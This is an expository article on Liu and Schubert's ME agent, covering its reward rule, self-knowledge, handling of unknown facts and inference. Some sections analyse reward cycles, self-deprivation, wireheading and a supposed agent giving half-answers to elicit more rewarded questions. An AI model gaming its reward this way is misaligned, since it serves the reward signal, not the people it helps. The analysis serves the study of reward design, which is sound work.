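# Agents that choose their own goals for reward and plan for them by logical inference

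## Agents that pursue goals of their own choosing

A self-motivated agent is a program or robot that chooses its own goals for the reward it expects from them. It has a rule that assigns a value to actions and states, including internal states such as hunger, fatigue or ignorance, and it does whatever seems likely to bring the most value over time. Most artificial agents instead look for a way to carry out a task that a user gives them, such as delivering a parcel.

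Daphne Liu and Lenhart Schubert, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, built an agent of this type and described it in papers published between 2009 and 2015. They named it ME (pronounced "em-ee"), for Motivated Explorer. ME is a Lisp program that moves about a small simulated world of named places and roads. It can eat, sleep, read, earn money, play the piano and answer questions that a user types, and it chooses for itself which of these to do next.

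### Reward, goal, plan, policy and inference

A man is at home on a free afternoon, a little hungry, with nobody telling him what to do. Eating would please him and a long walk would tire him. Reward measures how good or bad an action or state is for the agent, and negative rewards are called penalties. A goal is a state or activity that the agent plans to bring about, such as a plate of home-cooked pasta. A plan is the sequence of actions that gets the agent there, and the man's is to walk to the shop, buy the ingredients, carry them home, cook and eat. Most of these steps are a nuisance in themselves, and the plan is worth following only because the rewards at the end outweigh the penalties along the way. Liu and Schubert (2015), in *Toward Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, use almost the same errand to explain why ME might go for a walk that brings no reward in itself.

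A policy is another way of deciding what to do. It is a function π that assigns an action a = π(s) to every state s. "When hungry at home, open the fridge" is one entry in such a policy. The man may have learned it from many rewarding visits to the fridge, and he can follow it without thinking about what happens after the door opens.

Inference means deriving new statements from statements one already holds. Suppose the man knows that the shop shuts on public holidays and that today is one. He can conclude that the shop is shut and give up on pasta without leaving home, even if he has never found the shop shut before. With habit alone, he would have to walk there to find out.

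### Planners and reward-seekers

People combine all of this without noticing. AI research had mostly split it between two traditions. Liu and Schubert (2009) set out to join them in *Incorporating Planning and Reasoning into a Self-Motivated, Communicative Agent*.

Planning programs use symbolic descriptions of what each action requires and changes to search for a sequence of actions that ends in a desired state. A user supplies that state, and the program doesn't evaluate whether pursuing it is worthwhile in the long run. A classical planner may look for the most efficient route to its goal, but it doesn't account for rewards along the way.

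Reinforcement-learning agents do seek reward, and they learn a policy by finding out from experience which actions bring it in which states. Liu and Schubert write that such agents can only "behave reflexively, rather than reflectively". They object that reasoning about future actions and situations guides neither the policy nor the search for it. Such reasoning is usually not possible, they argue, because these agents lack symbolic descriptions of states that general methods of planning and inference could use. In the journal article, they add that learned policies are very specific to one domain and scale badly to worlds with a wide variety of things and situations.

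This picture of the field is somewhat simplified, and Liu and Schubert hedge it themselves. They refer to reinforcement learning "as most commonly understood" and mention systems that fall in between. One is KiRo, a table-soccer machine that estimates the expected utility of several sequences of moves before it acts. They reply that in-between systems generally either take their goals from outside or describe states by features instead of logical sentences, and so can't truly reason about them. They also discuss decision-theoretic agents, whose designers do aim for the best total utility over an agent's history. Their reply here is less definite. They think the knowledge behind a decision matters far more than the theory of how to choose, and they knew of no decision-theoretic agent that could reason and answer questions about itself at ME's level. The novelty they claim is therefore in combining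 ingredients that each had precedents.

In the belief-desire-intention architecture, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, an agent commits to a plan so that it has fewer possible futures to think about. This architecture starts from desires, but in ME desires rest on a more basic system of rewards and penalties. ME can therefore leave a plan that is still going well to pursue a new opportunity.

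*Learning from Less* (2025) joins a symbolic planner named Dylan to a reinforcement-learning agent. Given a goal and the rules of a game, Dylan generates candidate plans and uses them to shape the learner's rewards. This brings symbolic planning into the learning process, where Liu and Schubert found it missing in 2009, but the system still does not choose its own goal.

### From self-awareness to self-motivation

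ME grew out of an earlier project that was more about self-knowledge than reward. In *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, Schubert (2005) defined what he called explicit self-awareness. An agent with this property has general powers of reasoning and planning, and a model of itself of roughly human scope that covers its body, history, current situation, abilities, goals and knowledge. For its self-awareness to be explicit, the agent must also store its self-knowledge in a form that people can readily examine and interpret. It must be able to display that knowledge, preferably in ordinary language, and reason with it by the same methods that it applies to any other facts.

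One of Schubert's examples shows the last condition most clearly. A household robot's owner comes home and asks whether anyone phoned. The robot has no record of a call. It could conclude that there was none, but Schubert considered this shortcut extremely hazardous, since the robot may have been out of earshot. A self-aware robot would reason that it was conscious and near the phone the whole time, that it would have heard a ring, that it remembers such events for at least several days, and that it remembers none. It would also answer "no", but it would have grounds for the answer, nearly all of them facts about itself.

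Schubert distinguished this from weaker notions, such as a thermostat's ability to monitor itself or the ability of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early 1970s program that moved simulated blocks on command, to explain its actions. Neither has a self-model that a general reasoning system can use. Schubert also gave practical reasons for wanting the stronger property. An agent with it could recover from errors, notice gaps in its knowledge, and tell users which assumptions its advice depends on.

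*Metareasoning as an Integral Part of Commonsense and Autocognitive Reasoning* (Morbini and Schubert, 2008) reported progress on EPILOG, an inference system meant to meet these requirements. To answer "How old are you?", EPILOG combined its stored birth date, 1 January 1993, with general axioms about age and time, then computed the difference in years. EPILOG reasons about itself with the same machinery it uses to reason about the world. To determine whether it knows a statement, it runs its own question-answering procedure on that statement and checks the result.

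A system of this sort can say a good deal about itself when asked, but it also needs a "life plan" to guide what it does when nobody asks. This is a single plan for everything the agent does deliberately, whether physical, verbal or mental. The agent continually extends and revises the plan and carries it out piece by piece. Schubert called for a control structure built on a life plan in 2005, though Liu and Schubert, in *Combining Self-Motivation with Logical Planning and Inference in a Reward-Seeking Agent* (2010), credit the suggestion to Schubert's 2008 paper with Morbini. Liu approached the same subject through motivation in a survey subtitled "from externally motivated to internally motivated systems", which the Rochester department issued as a technical report in June 2008.

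ME followed within a year. In a talk on 8 March 2009, Liu and Schubert summed up its situation as a choice between drinking the juice and walking to Grove. The first paper called its results preliminary, and several of the tests it proposed had not yet been done. Liu and Schubert claimed only that ME met the requirements for explicit self-awareness "to some extent". ME has facts about its own location, possessions and condition. It can determine which actions are open to it and what it does and doesn't know, and it keeps a list of everything that has happened. Liu and Schubert pointed out that if one deleted all these first-person facts and left the rest of the program alone, ME would stand still, because it could no longer confirm the preconditions of its actions, which all involve some fact about ME. They called this a rather trivial test, and it is, but it shows why an agent that plans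 for its own reward needs a model of itself.

The 2009 version of ME presumed that anything it could not establish was false, and the 2010 paper gave it a more careful treatment of ignorance. Liu (2012) presented the work in her doctoral thesis, *Combining Self-Motivation with Planning and Inference in a Self-Motivated Cognitive Agent Framework*, which she defended on 12 December 2012. By then she and Schubert had also tested the framework on conventional planning problems to see whether a reward-seeking design could handle them. Their journal article, submitted in February 2012, gives the fullest account. It appeared online on 21 January 2014 and in print in August 2015. Learning, degrees of uncertainty and a real-world setting remained future work.

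### Three degrees of self-direction

"Choosing its own goals" can describe agents that differ a great deal in how much they control. Three degrees are worth separating.

1. The agent chooses goals under a fixed reward rule. Somebody else has settled what counts as good and how much it counts, and the agent works out what to pursue.
2. The agent computes or grades its own reward. The amount depends on the agent's own learning, for example on how novel an experience is to it, or on the agent's verdict on its own work.
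3. The agent changes the reward rule, so that things which used to earn reward stop earning it, or the reverse.

ME chooses its own goals, but only under a fixed reward rule that its designers wrote. In the journal article, Liu and Schubert say that whoever sets up an agent in their framework writes the functions that measure the utility of actions and states. They call the rewards subjective and compare them with human pleasure in food, company or discovery, but the comparison concerns how rewards affect ME's choices, not where they come from. ME's anticipated rewards differed between experiments because Liu and Schubert changed them.

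One entry in the rule comes close to self-computed reward. ME earns reward for each fact in a text that it doesn't yet know, so it earns less for reading the same note a second time. The total depends on what ME knows, but the designers set the amount per fact, and ME neither judges how interesting a fact is nor learns to value some facts above others.

Liu and Schubert imagined a version of ME whose rewards would shift with experience. At first, only intrinsically pleasant or unpleasant things would have value. Other actions and states would gain or lose value as ME found that they tended to lead to good or bad outcomes, much as Pavlov's dog came to respond to the bell. Liu and Schubert don't specify whether these acquired values would only steer ME's choices or also count towards the total it tries to maximise. In the first case, ME would have learned to predict reward better under the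 original rule. In the second, the reward rule itself would have changed, and an agent could in principle do well by coming to like whatever is easy to get. This borders on wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward signal or alters its reward rule instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Whether a reward-seeker must be selfish

In 2010, Liu and Schubert rejected the worry that an agent acting for its own reward would be single-minded and self-indulgent. They wrote that an agent that "enjoys" acquiring knowledge, exploring, conversing and satisfying what it takes to be the user's goals can appear curious, interactive and helpful. Here "enjoys" means only that the reward rule assigns these activities positive values. In 2009 they had used the term "vicarious satisfaction" for the reward that ME would get from answering a question or helping another agent in its world.

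Liu and Schubert's long-term aim was an agent that could hold a conversation, so they made answering a user's question one of ME's more rewarding actions and penalized leaving one unanswered. A question changes the rewards available to ME but doesn't oblige it to answer. ME answers when answering looks like the best next step, so, as Liu and Schubert note, the user may have to wait.

Liu and Schubert claim that an agent pursuing its own reward can behave helpfully. This seems right, because the states it finds rewarding can concern somebody else. They don't address the objection that an agent which helps because it is rewarded for helping still has selfish motives, and that objection is hard to answer. ME gets its largest reward for answering when it reaches a state in which the user knows the answer. It counts that state as reached once it has given an answer, because it assumes that the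 user believes what it says. Its helpfulness also depends on the reward rule. If an answered question were worth nothing and silence carried no penalty, the agent would be just as self-motivated but would have no reason to reply.

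## How internal states become rewards

ME's reward depends on both what it does and how its condition changes. In experiments that Liu and Schubert reported in 2010, ME starts at home with a hunger level of 4, and there is a pizza in the house. Eating earns ME twice its hunger level in points, which is 8 here. It also reduces ME's hunger to 0, and ME gets a point for each level by which its hunger falls, which adds 4. Eating the pizza therefore earns 12 points in total.

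One part can also add points while the other subtracts them. A walk is worth 3 points minus ME's fatigue when it sets out. ME loses a point for each level of fatigue the walk adds, and the road from home to the plaza adds one. A rested ME earns 3 − 1 = 2 points for the first such walk, 1 point for the second and nothing for the third. After that, each walk loses it points until it sleeps.

The 2015 article by Liu and Schubert uses a revised list of action values and a larger world with a job, things to buy and lessons to take.

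| Activity | Value in 2010 | Value in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 2 × hunger | 4 × hunger |
| Drink | 50 | 4 × thirst |
| Walk | 3 − fatigue | 5 − fatigue |
| Sleep | fatigue | 4 × fatigue |
| Play the piano | 3 | 3 |
| Read | 5 | 7 for each fact ME doesn't know |
| Ask another agent whether something is true | 3 | 5 |
| Answer the user | 10 | 10 |
| Cook | – | 7 × hunger |
| Work for money | – | 10 |
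| Buy something | – | 7 − its cost |
| Take a swimming or cooking lesson | – | 10 − fatigue |
| Swim | – | 12 |

In both versions, ME also loses points when it becomes hungrier, thirstier, more tired or bored, and gains points when it recovers. In the 2010 version, each level of change is worth one point, as is becoming bored or recovering from boredom. The 2015 article gives no exact rate, only that such changes usually involve a small number of points, and it adds gains for improvements such as a new possession.

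The change to drinking makes the most difference. Under the 2010 rule, ME earns 50 points for a drink at any thirst level above zero. Under the 2015 rule, the same drink has an action value of 8 at a thirst level of 2. Eating and sleeping, by contrast, became worth more for each level of hunger or fatigue they remove.

### Curiosity and helpfulness as entries in the rule

ME's curiosity and helpfulness both come from entries in the reward rule rather than from separate mechanisms. ME gets 10 points for answering a question and another 50 for reaching a state in which the user has an answer, and it loses 20 points for each step on which it leaves a question open. Suppose ME is next to some juice, with a thirst level of 2, when a question arrives. Under the 2010 rule, the drink is worth 52 points and the answer 60. ME collects 112 points if it answers first and then drinks, but only 92 if it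 drinks first, because the question stays open for one step. Without the penalty, both orders would bring 112 points and ME would have no reason to answer first.

ME loses nothing when a question arrives, so each new question is a chance to earn 60 points. Under this rule, an agent that could prompt the user to ask more questions, for instance by giving half an answer, would have a reason to do so. ME has no such action and can only wait to be asked.

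The entries for curiosity differ in how often ME can collect them. ME can ask another agent whether something is true only if it doesn't know the answer and believes the other agent does, so it can't earn points by asking again once it has the answer. In 2010, reading was worth 5 points whether or not ME learned anything. Under the 2015 rule, ME earns 21 points for the three facts in the note the first time it reads them and none after that. The 2015 rule models curiosity better and stops ME from earning points by rereading facts it already knows.

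### A profitable round trip to the plaza

The 2010 paper includes a log of one 20-action run, in which other repetitions do earn reward. After eating the pizza, ME walks to the plaza, where there is juice, walks home without drinking any, and sleeps. It can't drink the juice because the drink operator requires ME to know whether the juice is drinkable. Only guru, the other agent in this world, can tell it that, and guru is at Grove.

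ME still gained points from the trip. In the log, ME starts with no hunger or fatigue. Each walk adds one level of fatigue, and a sleep removes all fatigue but adds one level of hunger. ME's thirst doesn't change. If ME eats after the sleep, it returns to its starting state. Under the published values, the points add up as follows.

| Step | Action value | Change of state | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
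| Walk to the plaza | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Walk home | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sleep | 2 | +2 − 1 | 3 |
| Eat | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Liu and Schubert don't make this calculation. In their logged run, ME visits Grove and sleeps again before it eats, so one meal removes two levels of hunger. In the calculation, ME loses points by getting tired and hungry but regains them by recovering, so the changes of state add up to zero and all 9 net points come from the action values.

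Such a loop is a reward cycle, in which the agent returns to where it began with more reward but nothing achieved. Part of the gain here comes from self-deprivation. ME loses 1 point when a level of hunger arises and gains 3 when it eats, 2 for the action and 1 for the relief, so it ends up 2 points better off for having been hungry. With the 2015 action values, the same four steps would bring 5 + 4 + 8 + 4 = 21 points if food were still freely available at home, so the revision made this loop more rewarding.

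Nine points is still low for four actions. Counted the same way, ME could have earned 58 points in five actions by walking to Grove, asking guru about the juice, walking home, walking on to the plaza, and drinking the juice. The loop would mainly attract an agent that had no better option within reach.

The printed rule implies nine points, but ME may have received a different amount. The published values add up to about 113 points for the 20 logged actions, while Liu and Schubert report a total of 191 for that run, so the program must have counted something that the paper doesn't list.

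### Why some rewards cancel around a loop

Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered reward cycles in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. They gave it extra reward for riding towards the goal but no punishment for riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It gained reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

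Extra reward that is meant to guide a learner towards the real goal is known as shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a designer can add it without changing which behaviour is best. Their method attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

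F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step the agent waits for it. When γ = 1, there is no discounting, and the extra reward is the change in potential.

The potential works like height above sea level. A walker who gains a point for each metre climbed and loses one for each metre descended ends every round trip with nothing, whatever the route. For a loop through three states A, B and C, the extra rewards without discounting are

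[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel even with discounting. After k steps from state s₀ to state s_k, the discounted total of the extra reward is γᵏΦ(s_k) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as k grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy the agent might follow from s₀. The extra reward therefore shifts the value of every policy equally, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

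In an example from Klassen's slides, a cyclist moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point with every move. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist can go back and forth forever and gain a point each time. To repair this with potentials, the designer gives successive states the values 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gains 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points overall, as it did before any shaping.

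Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that extra reward that isn't potential-based may make the agent prefer a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, this converse depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, and Porteus had published related results on transformations in 1975. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with different estimates of how good its actions are. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how to get reward, without changing what counts as reward.

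ME's points for changes in hunger, thirst and fatigue have this form. If Φ is minus the sum of the three levels, the 2010 rule gives ME Φ(s′) − Φ(s) points for each change of state, which is the shaping formula with γ = 1. These points therefore cancel in the round trip to the plaza, and they nearly cancel over the whole logged run. ME ends the run with 4 levels less hunger, 2 less thirst and 1 more fatigue than at the start, so these changes contribute 5 of the 113 points.

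ME loses points when it becomes hungry but not for staying hungry, so it loses no more points in a long fast than in a short one that reaches the same level of hunger. The state points matter mainly because ME looks only a few actions ahead. Within such a short plan, they add up to the difference between ME's condition at the end and its condition now, so plans that would leave it starving or exhausted score lower. The action values are not offset by matching losses, and ME can collect them again on every lap.

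In their later tests on standard planning problems, Liu and Schubert paired gains with losses. One of these problems was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The agent gained points for each disk in its final place and lost the same number if it moved that disk away again, so it couldn't build up points by moving a disk back and forth.

Another task was to carry coloured balls to target squares. The agent earned 100 points for picking up a ball and another 100 for putting it down on its target. Liu and Schubert didn't let it pick up balls from the target squares. They give no reason for this, but without the restriction the agent could have repeatedly lifted and replaced a delivered ball, earning 200 points each time. A reward rule based on potentials would prevent every such loop, not just this one, but the designer would have to find a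 suitable potential.

In practice, the guarantee may matter more than any gain in speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared shaping methods on a humanoid robot and found that potentials made learning only marginally faster. Their main advantage was that results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

### Reward as the reduction of a drive

The potential in this theory can be anything the designer likes. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body instead. They build on the drive-reduction theory of the psychologist Clark Hull, in which an outcome is rewarding because it meets a bodily need. Animals have to keep variables such as temperature and blood glucose close to an ideal value, the setpoint. Let h_i,t be the level of variable i at time t, and let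 h*_i be its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive D as the distance between the internal state H_t, which is the list of all these levels, and the setpoint:

D(H_t) = (Σ_i |h*_i − h_i,t|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If an outcome, such as a meal, changes the internal state by K_t, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) − D(H_t + K_t)

The exponents n and m determine how different needs combine. With both set to 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*). An animal with a thirst of 3 and no hunger then has a drive of 3, so a drink that ends its thirst is worth 3. If its hunger is 4, its drive is 5, and the same drink lowers it only to 4, so the drink is worth 1. Keramati and Gutkin see this as matching experiments in which one need suppresses another, such as hunger inhibiting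 sexual behaviour. ME's rule, by contrast, counts each need separately, so a drink is worth as much to a starving ME as to one that has just eaten.

Under this definition, a meal can bring more reward to a hungrier animal, but the animal gains nothing overall by going hungry first, because it loses as much reward while getting hungrier as it later gains from the larger reward for eating. With a single need, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of hunger. An animal that eats when its hunger is 1 earns 1. If it waits until its hunger is 3, it loses 9 − 1 = 8 while waiting and then earns 9 by eating until it is full, which again totals 1. Under the 2010 rule, however, ME would gain by waiting. It would earn 3 points by eating at a hunger of 1, but if it waited until its hunger was 3, it would lose 2 points and then earn 9, for a total of 7.

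Without discounting, then, the profit in self-deprivation disappears. But so does any reason to avoid deprivation that the agent can make up for later. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the total reward would depend only on where the agent starts and finishes, even if it came close to death in between. They conclude that an agent has to discount future rewards if reward is to keep its body stable. For any path that ends at the setpoint, they prove that

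discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of drives

where D₀ is the drive at the start and the sum covers the drive after each step. Since D₀ is fixed, the agent can raise its total reward only by keeping its drive low, and as soon as possible. The total can never exceed D₀. An agent that starts at its setpoint can do no better than zero, and any detour through hunger or fatigue loses points. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives the same relation for an agent that acts continuously instead of in steps.

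If the potential in the shaping formula is minus the drive, the shaping reward for a step is D(H_t) − γD(H_t+1). The homeostatic reward is smaller by (1 − γ)D(H_t+1), so with discounting it equals a shaping term, which can't affect which policy is best, minus a penalty at every step for whatever drive remains. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is a tenth of the remaining drive, whereas the 2010 rule has no penalty for staying hungry.

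An ME with only this kind of reward would not have made its trip to the plaza. If its drive were the sum of hunger and fatigue, the two walks would bring −1 each and the sleep and the meal +1 each, for a total of zero. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about −0.36, which is worse than staying at home.

A homeostatic agent may move away from its setpoint to prepare for a later disturbance. Keramati and Gutkin discuss experiments in which animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with drive-reduction reward learned the same response, because warming up early made the later deviation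 smaller. Nobody had to assign warming up a value of its own, so this response doesn't raise the question that Liu and Schubert's designers face of which behaviours to reward.

### Where the profit comes back

The result depends on the agent correctly measuring how much its drive falls. Keramati and Gutkin think animals estimate this from taste and smell, because a mouthful is rewarding long before it is digested. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when the water came by mouth but not when it went straight into the stomach, although both routes quenched their thirst.

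The estimate of how much a food will reduce hunger can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin give the example of saccharin, which tastes as if it would reduce hunger but has no calories. A hungry animal that trusts the taste gets a reward from each sip but stays just as hungry, so it can collect the same reward again. This is a reward cycle with a single step. Keramati and Gutkin say their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

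Hunger also becomes profitable again when food gives pleasure unrelated to need. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the state of the body. In their simulations, an agent with normal food ate until it reached its setpoint and stayed there, while an agent with palatable food settled above it. An agent that gets T from every meal also has a reason to burn energy so that it can eat again. ME's action values work the same way. The 2010 value for eating amounts to a drive reduction of one point per level plus a bonus of two points per level, and the bonus makes hunger profitable.

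A designer could delete the bonuses, but that would remove much of what ME does. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge. Answering a question or reading a note restores no such variable. An ME whose only needs were food, drink and rest would meet those needs and otherwise do nothing. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that rewards for exploration could complement homeostatic ones. This would restore some curiosity but also bring back rewards that need not cancel out.

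### Loops that are supposed to happen

Liu and Schubert write that the best behaviour for an agent in a world like ME's may be to repeat the same sequence of actions indefinitely, acquiring the means of reward, using them up and starting again. ME might work, spend its wages on ingredients, cook and eat, and then go back to work with no more money than it had before, much as people do. If an agent's entire reward came from potentials without discounting, every loop would total zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer this loop to another or to sitting still.

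Homeostatic agents also return repeatedly to earlier states, because their energy runs down whatever they do and they have to keep finding food. But they gain nothing by making their need for food larger than it had to be. Whether an agent can gain by increasing its own need seems a better test of a reward rule than whether it ever returns to an earlier state. By this test, the cycle of working and eating is sound where ME's hunger grows by itself, but the bonus for relieving extra hunger is a flaw.

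The test doesn't settle how to judge the walk to the plaza, because someone may simply enjoy walking. If Liu and Schubert meant walking to be a pleasure, ME had a pleasant outing, slept well and came home hungry. The evidence suggests more strongly that they meant the points for walking as an incentive. Their list of ME's pleasurable activities in the 2015 article includes eating, drinking, cooking, swimming and playing the piano, but not walking. They say they attached rewards to all of ME's activities to give it a general disposition to act. They also explain ME's walks by the rewards that follow, although both versions of the rule give a rested ME points for walking. If those points were only meant to get ME moving, Liu and Schubert could have set them to zero and let ME find a reason for each trip by looking ahead.

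## What the agent knows and how it infers more

ME can collect a reward listed in the reward rule only if it knows, or can infer from what it knows, enough to act. In the logged run from 2010, it passed up a drink worth 50 points because it didn't know whether the juice was drinkable.

### The world and ME's version of it

The program's simulation holds every fact about every place, but ME has a separate knowledge base that holds only what it started with or has since seen, read, heard or inferred. Liu warned in her thesis defence that this knowledge may be incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. In the 2015 experiments, ME starts with the road map, some general rules about types of things, and a description of what its own actions do. Beyond this and facts about itself, it initially knows only that there is a playable piano at home, where the pasta ingredients are and what they cost, and that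 there is a readable note at the company.

When ME arrives somewhere, it learns the visible facts about the things there. The designer can hide a type of fact by marking its predicate as occluded. (The predicate is the part of a statement that describes its subject, such as "is drinkable" in "the juice is drinkable".) In the 2015 world, Liu and Schubert hid four predicates: what a thing contains, what an agent knows, whether something is edible and whether it is drinkable. So when ME stands beside the juice, it can see the juice but not whether it is drinkable. ME can always see facts about itself, including what it knows, but it can't see what guru knows. It can discover a hidden fact by asking, reading or inferring, and then remember it.

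ME's beliefs about its own actions can be wrong too. In the 2010 log, ME sleeps four times, each time expecting to need 8 time steps, but each sleep takes only 4 in the simulation. ME's knowledge base records that it is rested, but ME cannot correct its descriptions of actions, so it expects 8 again the next time. The error did little harm there because the reward rule does not penalize time itself.

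### From "false" to "unknown"

Many planning programs rely on the closed-world assumption, the rule that a statement absent from the knowledge base counts as false. This saves a lot of storage, because a huge number of statements are false even in a small world. The assumption works if the knowledge base contains every true fact that matters, but ME's does not.

The 2009 version of ME made this assumption anyway, and Liu and Schubert called it excessively sceptical. In their example, a hungry agent that doesn't know whether there is any food shouldn't conclude that there is none, but should try to find out and still consider eating. They suggested that ME should treat facts it doesn't know as false only when they are visible facts about places it has visited.

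The 2010 version adopted this idea and kept the closed-world assumption for two other kinds of statement, those about roads and those about ME itself. Liu and Schubert (2011), in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, the preprint of their journal article, set out the procedure for any specific statement that isn't about somebody's knowledge:

1. If the statement is in ME's description of the current state, it is true.
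2. If its negation is there, it is false.
3. If neither is there and the statement is about roads, such as whether path5 is a road, it is false.
4. If its subject is ME, it is false.
5. If its predicate is visible and its subject is with ME or at a place ME has visited, it is false.
6. Otherwise, it is unknown.

For a negated statement, ME evaluates the statement without the negation and swaps true and false. "Unknown" stays as it is.

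When a user asks whether guru can fly, ME finds no answer in its knowledge base. But it has met guru, and flying ability is a visible property in this world, so step 5 gives "no". ME also has no record of whether guru likes pizza, but the designers hid likes and dislikes in that example, so ME reaches step 6 and replies that it doesn't know. When asked what is tasty, ME answers that it doesn't know whether anything other than itself is tasty. It excludes itself because it has no record of being tasty, so by step 4 it concludes that it isn't.

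Step 4 depends on how the designer phrases a fact. If nothing in the knowledge base mentions ME having a certain key, "ME has the key" is false. "The key belongs to ME" means much the same, but its subject is the key, so with a hidden predicate it would be unknown. The old assumption also still affects some answers to open questions. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks who is animate, and ME names itself and guru and says it assumes there is nobody else. By its own procedure, it should leave open who might be at a place it has never visited.

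### Knowing that and knowing whether

ME uses introspection to answer questions about what it knows. An agent that holds a statement to be true should also hold that it knows the statement, without storing this as a further fact. So ME, like EPILOG, evaluates the statement itself and uses the result to answer the question.

| ME's verdict on the statement | "ME knows that it is true" | "ME knows whether it is true" |
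|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| False | False | True |
| Unknown | False | False |

This only works because ME gave up the full closed-world assumption. If it had kept that assumption and used the same introspection procedure, it would have judged "the juice is drinkable" to be false, concluded that it knew whether the juice was drinkable, and had no reason to ask. The 2009 version did ask guru about food, presumably because "ME knows whether the pizza is edible" was also missing from its knowledge base and so counted as false. If so, ME treated the pizza as inedible while also holding that it didn't know whether the pizza was edible.

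ME has no knowledge base to consult for other agents, so it has to guess what they know. It assumes that, like itself, they know the facts about themselves. Liu and Schubert call this a type of simulative inference. According to the 2015 article, ME otherwise assumes that other agents know only what it knows they know. The published answers about guru are more cautious than this. The table compares them with the printed procedure's results if ME has no stored information about guru's knowledge.

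| Question | ME's published answer | Printed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Does guru know that guru can fly? | Guru knows that it can't | No |
| Does guru know whether guru likes pizza? | Yes | No |
| Does guru know whether ME likes pizza? | ME doesn't know | No |
| Does guru know that path3 is navigable? | ME doesn't know | No |
| Does guru know that ME is bored? | No | No |

The answer about guru's own taste in pizza shows the purpose of simulative inference. ME doesn't know whether guru likes pizza but is sure that guru knows. The printed procedure gets this case wrong because it first checks whether *ME* can settle the matter, and returns "no" if ME can't. The papers' prose description gets it right, but read literally, it would also imply that guru knows it can fly, even though ME believes guru can't fly.

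A simple rule would account for all five answers. ME says "no" when asked whether guru knows something false, since nobody can know a falsehood. It says "yes" when asked whether guru knows a fact about guru, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The program may have used a similar rule. This rule would be better for an agent that talks to people, because ME has no grounds for telling a user that guru doesn't know about path3. In a footnote, Liu and Schubert concede that their assumption about other agents could be weakened, but say they cared more about modelling ME's knowledge realistically.

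### What follows from a sasquatch

ME also derives new facts from general rules. One rule in Liu and Schubert's examples is that every sasquatch has an IQ of 50:

((sasquatch ?x) => (has_IQ ?x 50))

The question mark indicates a variable, which can stand for anything in the world. If ME learns that Moe is a sasquatch, it puts Moe in place of ?x and adds the fact that Moe has an IQ of 50. Conclusions can trigger further rules. The article also includes the rules that a sasquatch is animate and that anything animate can talk, so ME can conclude in two steps that Moe can talk.

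This is forward inference, which starts from known facts and derives what follows from them, whether or not anyone has asked. ME does this for every state it reaches and every state it predicts when looking ahead, so it can take into account consequences that its description of an action doesn't mention. Liu and Schubert limit this process because some rules can keep producing new statements forever.

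The limit can cause errors under the closed-world assumption. If a fact about ME follows from what it knows, but only after more inference steps than the limit allows, the fact will be missing from ME's description of the state, and step 4 will make it false instead of unknown. In the present, ME's observations of itself would correct the mistake, but ME can't observe itself in an imagined future.

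The rules are also weaker than ordinary logical reasoning. In the 2015 version, their conditions and conclusions must all be positive. ME can't conclude that Moe isn't a sasquatch from the fact that he has an IQ of 120. Nor can it use the knowledge that a key is in one of two boxes to conclude that the key is in the second after finding the first empty.

### How knowledge opens a route to reward

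ME considers an action only if it believes that all the action's preconditions hold. One precondition of drinking is that the drink is drinkable. In 2010, Liu and Schubert also required ME to know whether the drink is drinkable, but the 2015 version leaves this out. The change doesn't affect what ME needs to know, because if ME judges the drink drinkable, it already knows by introspection that it knows this.

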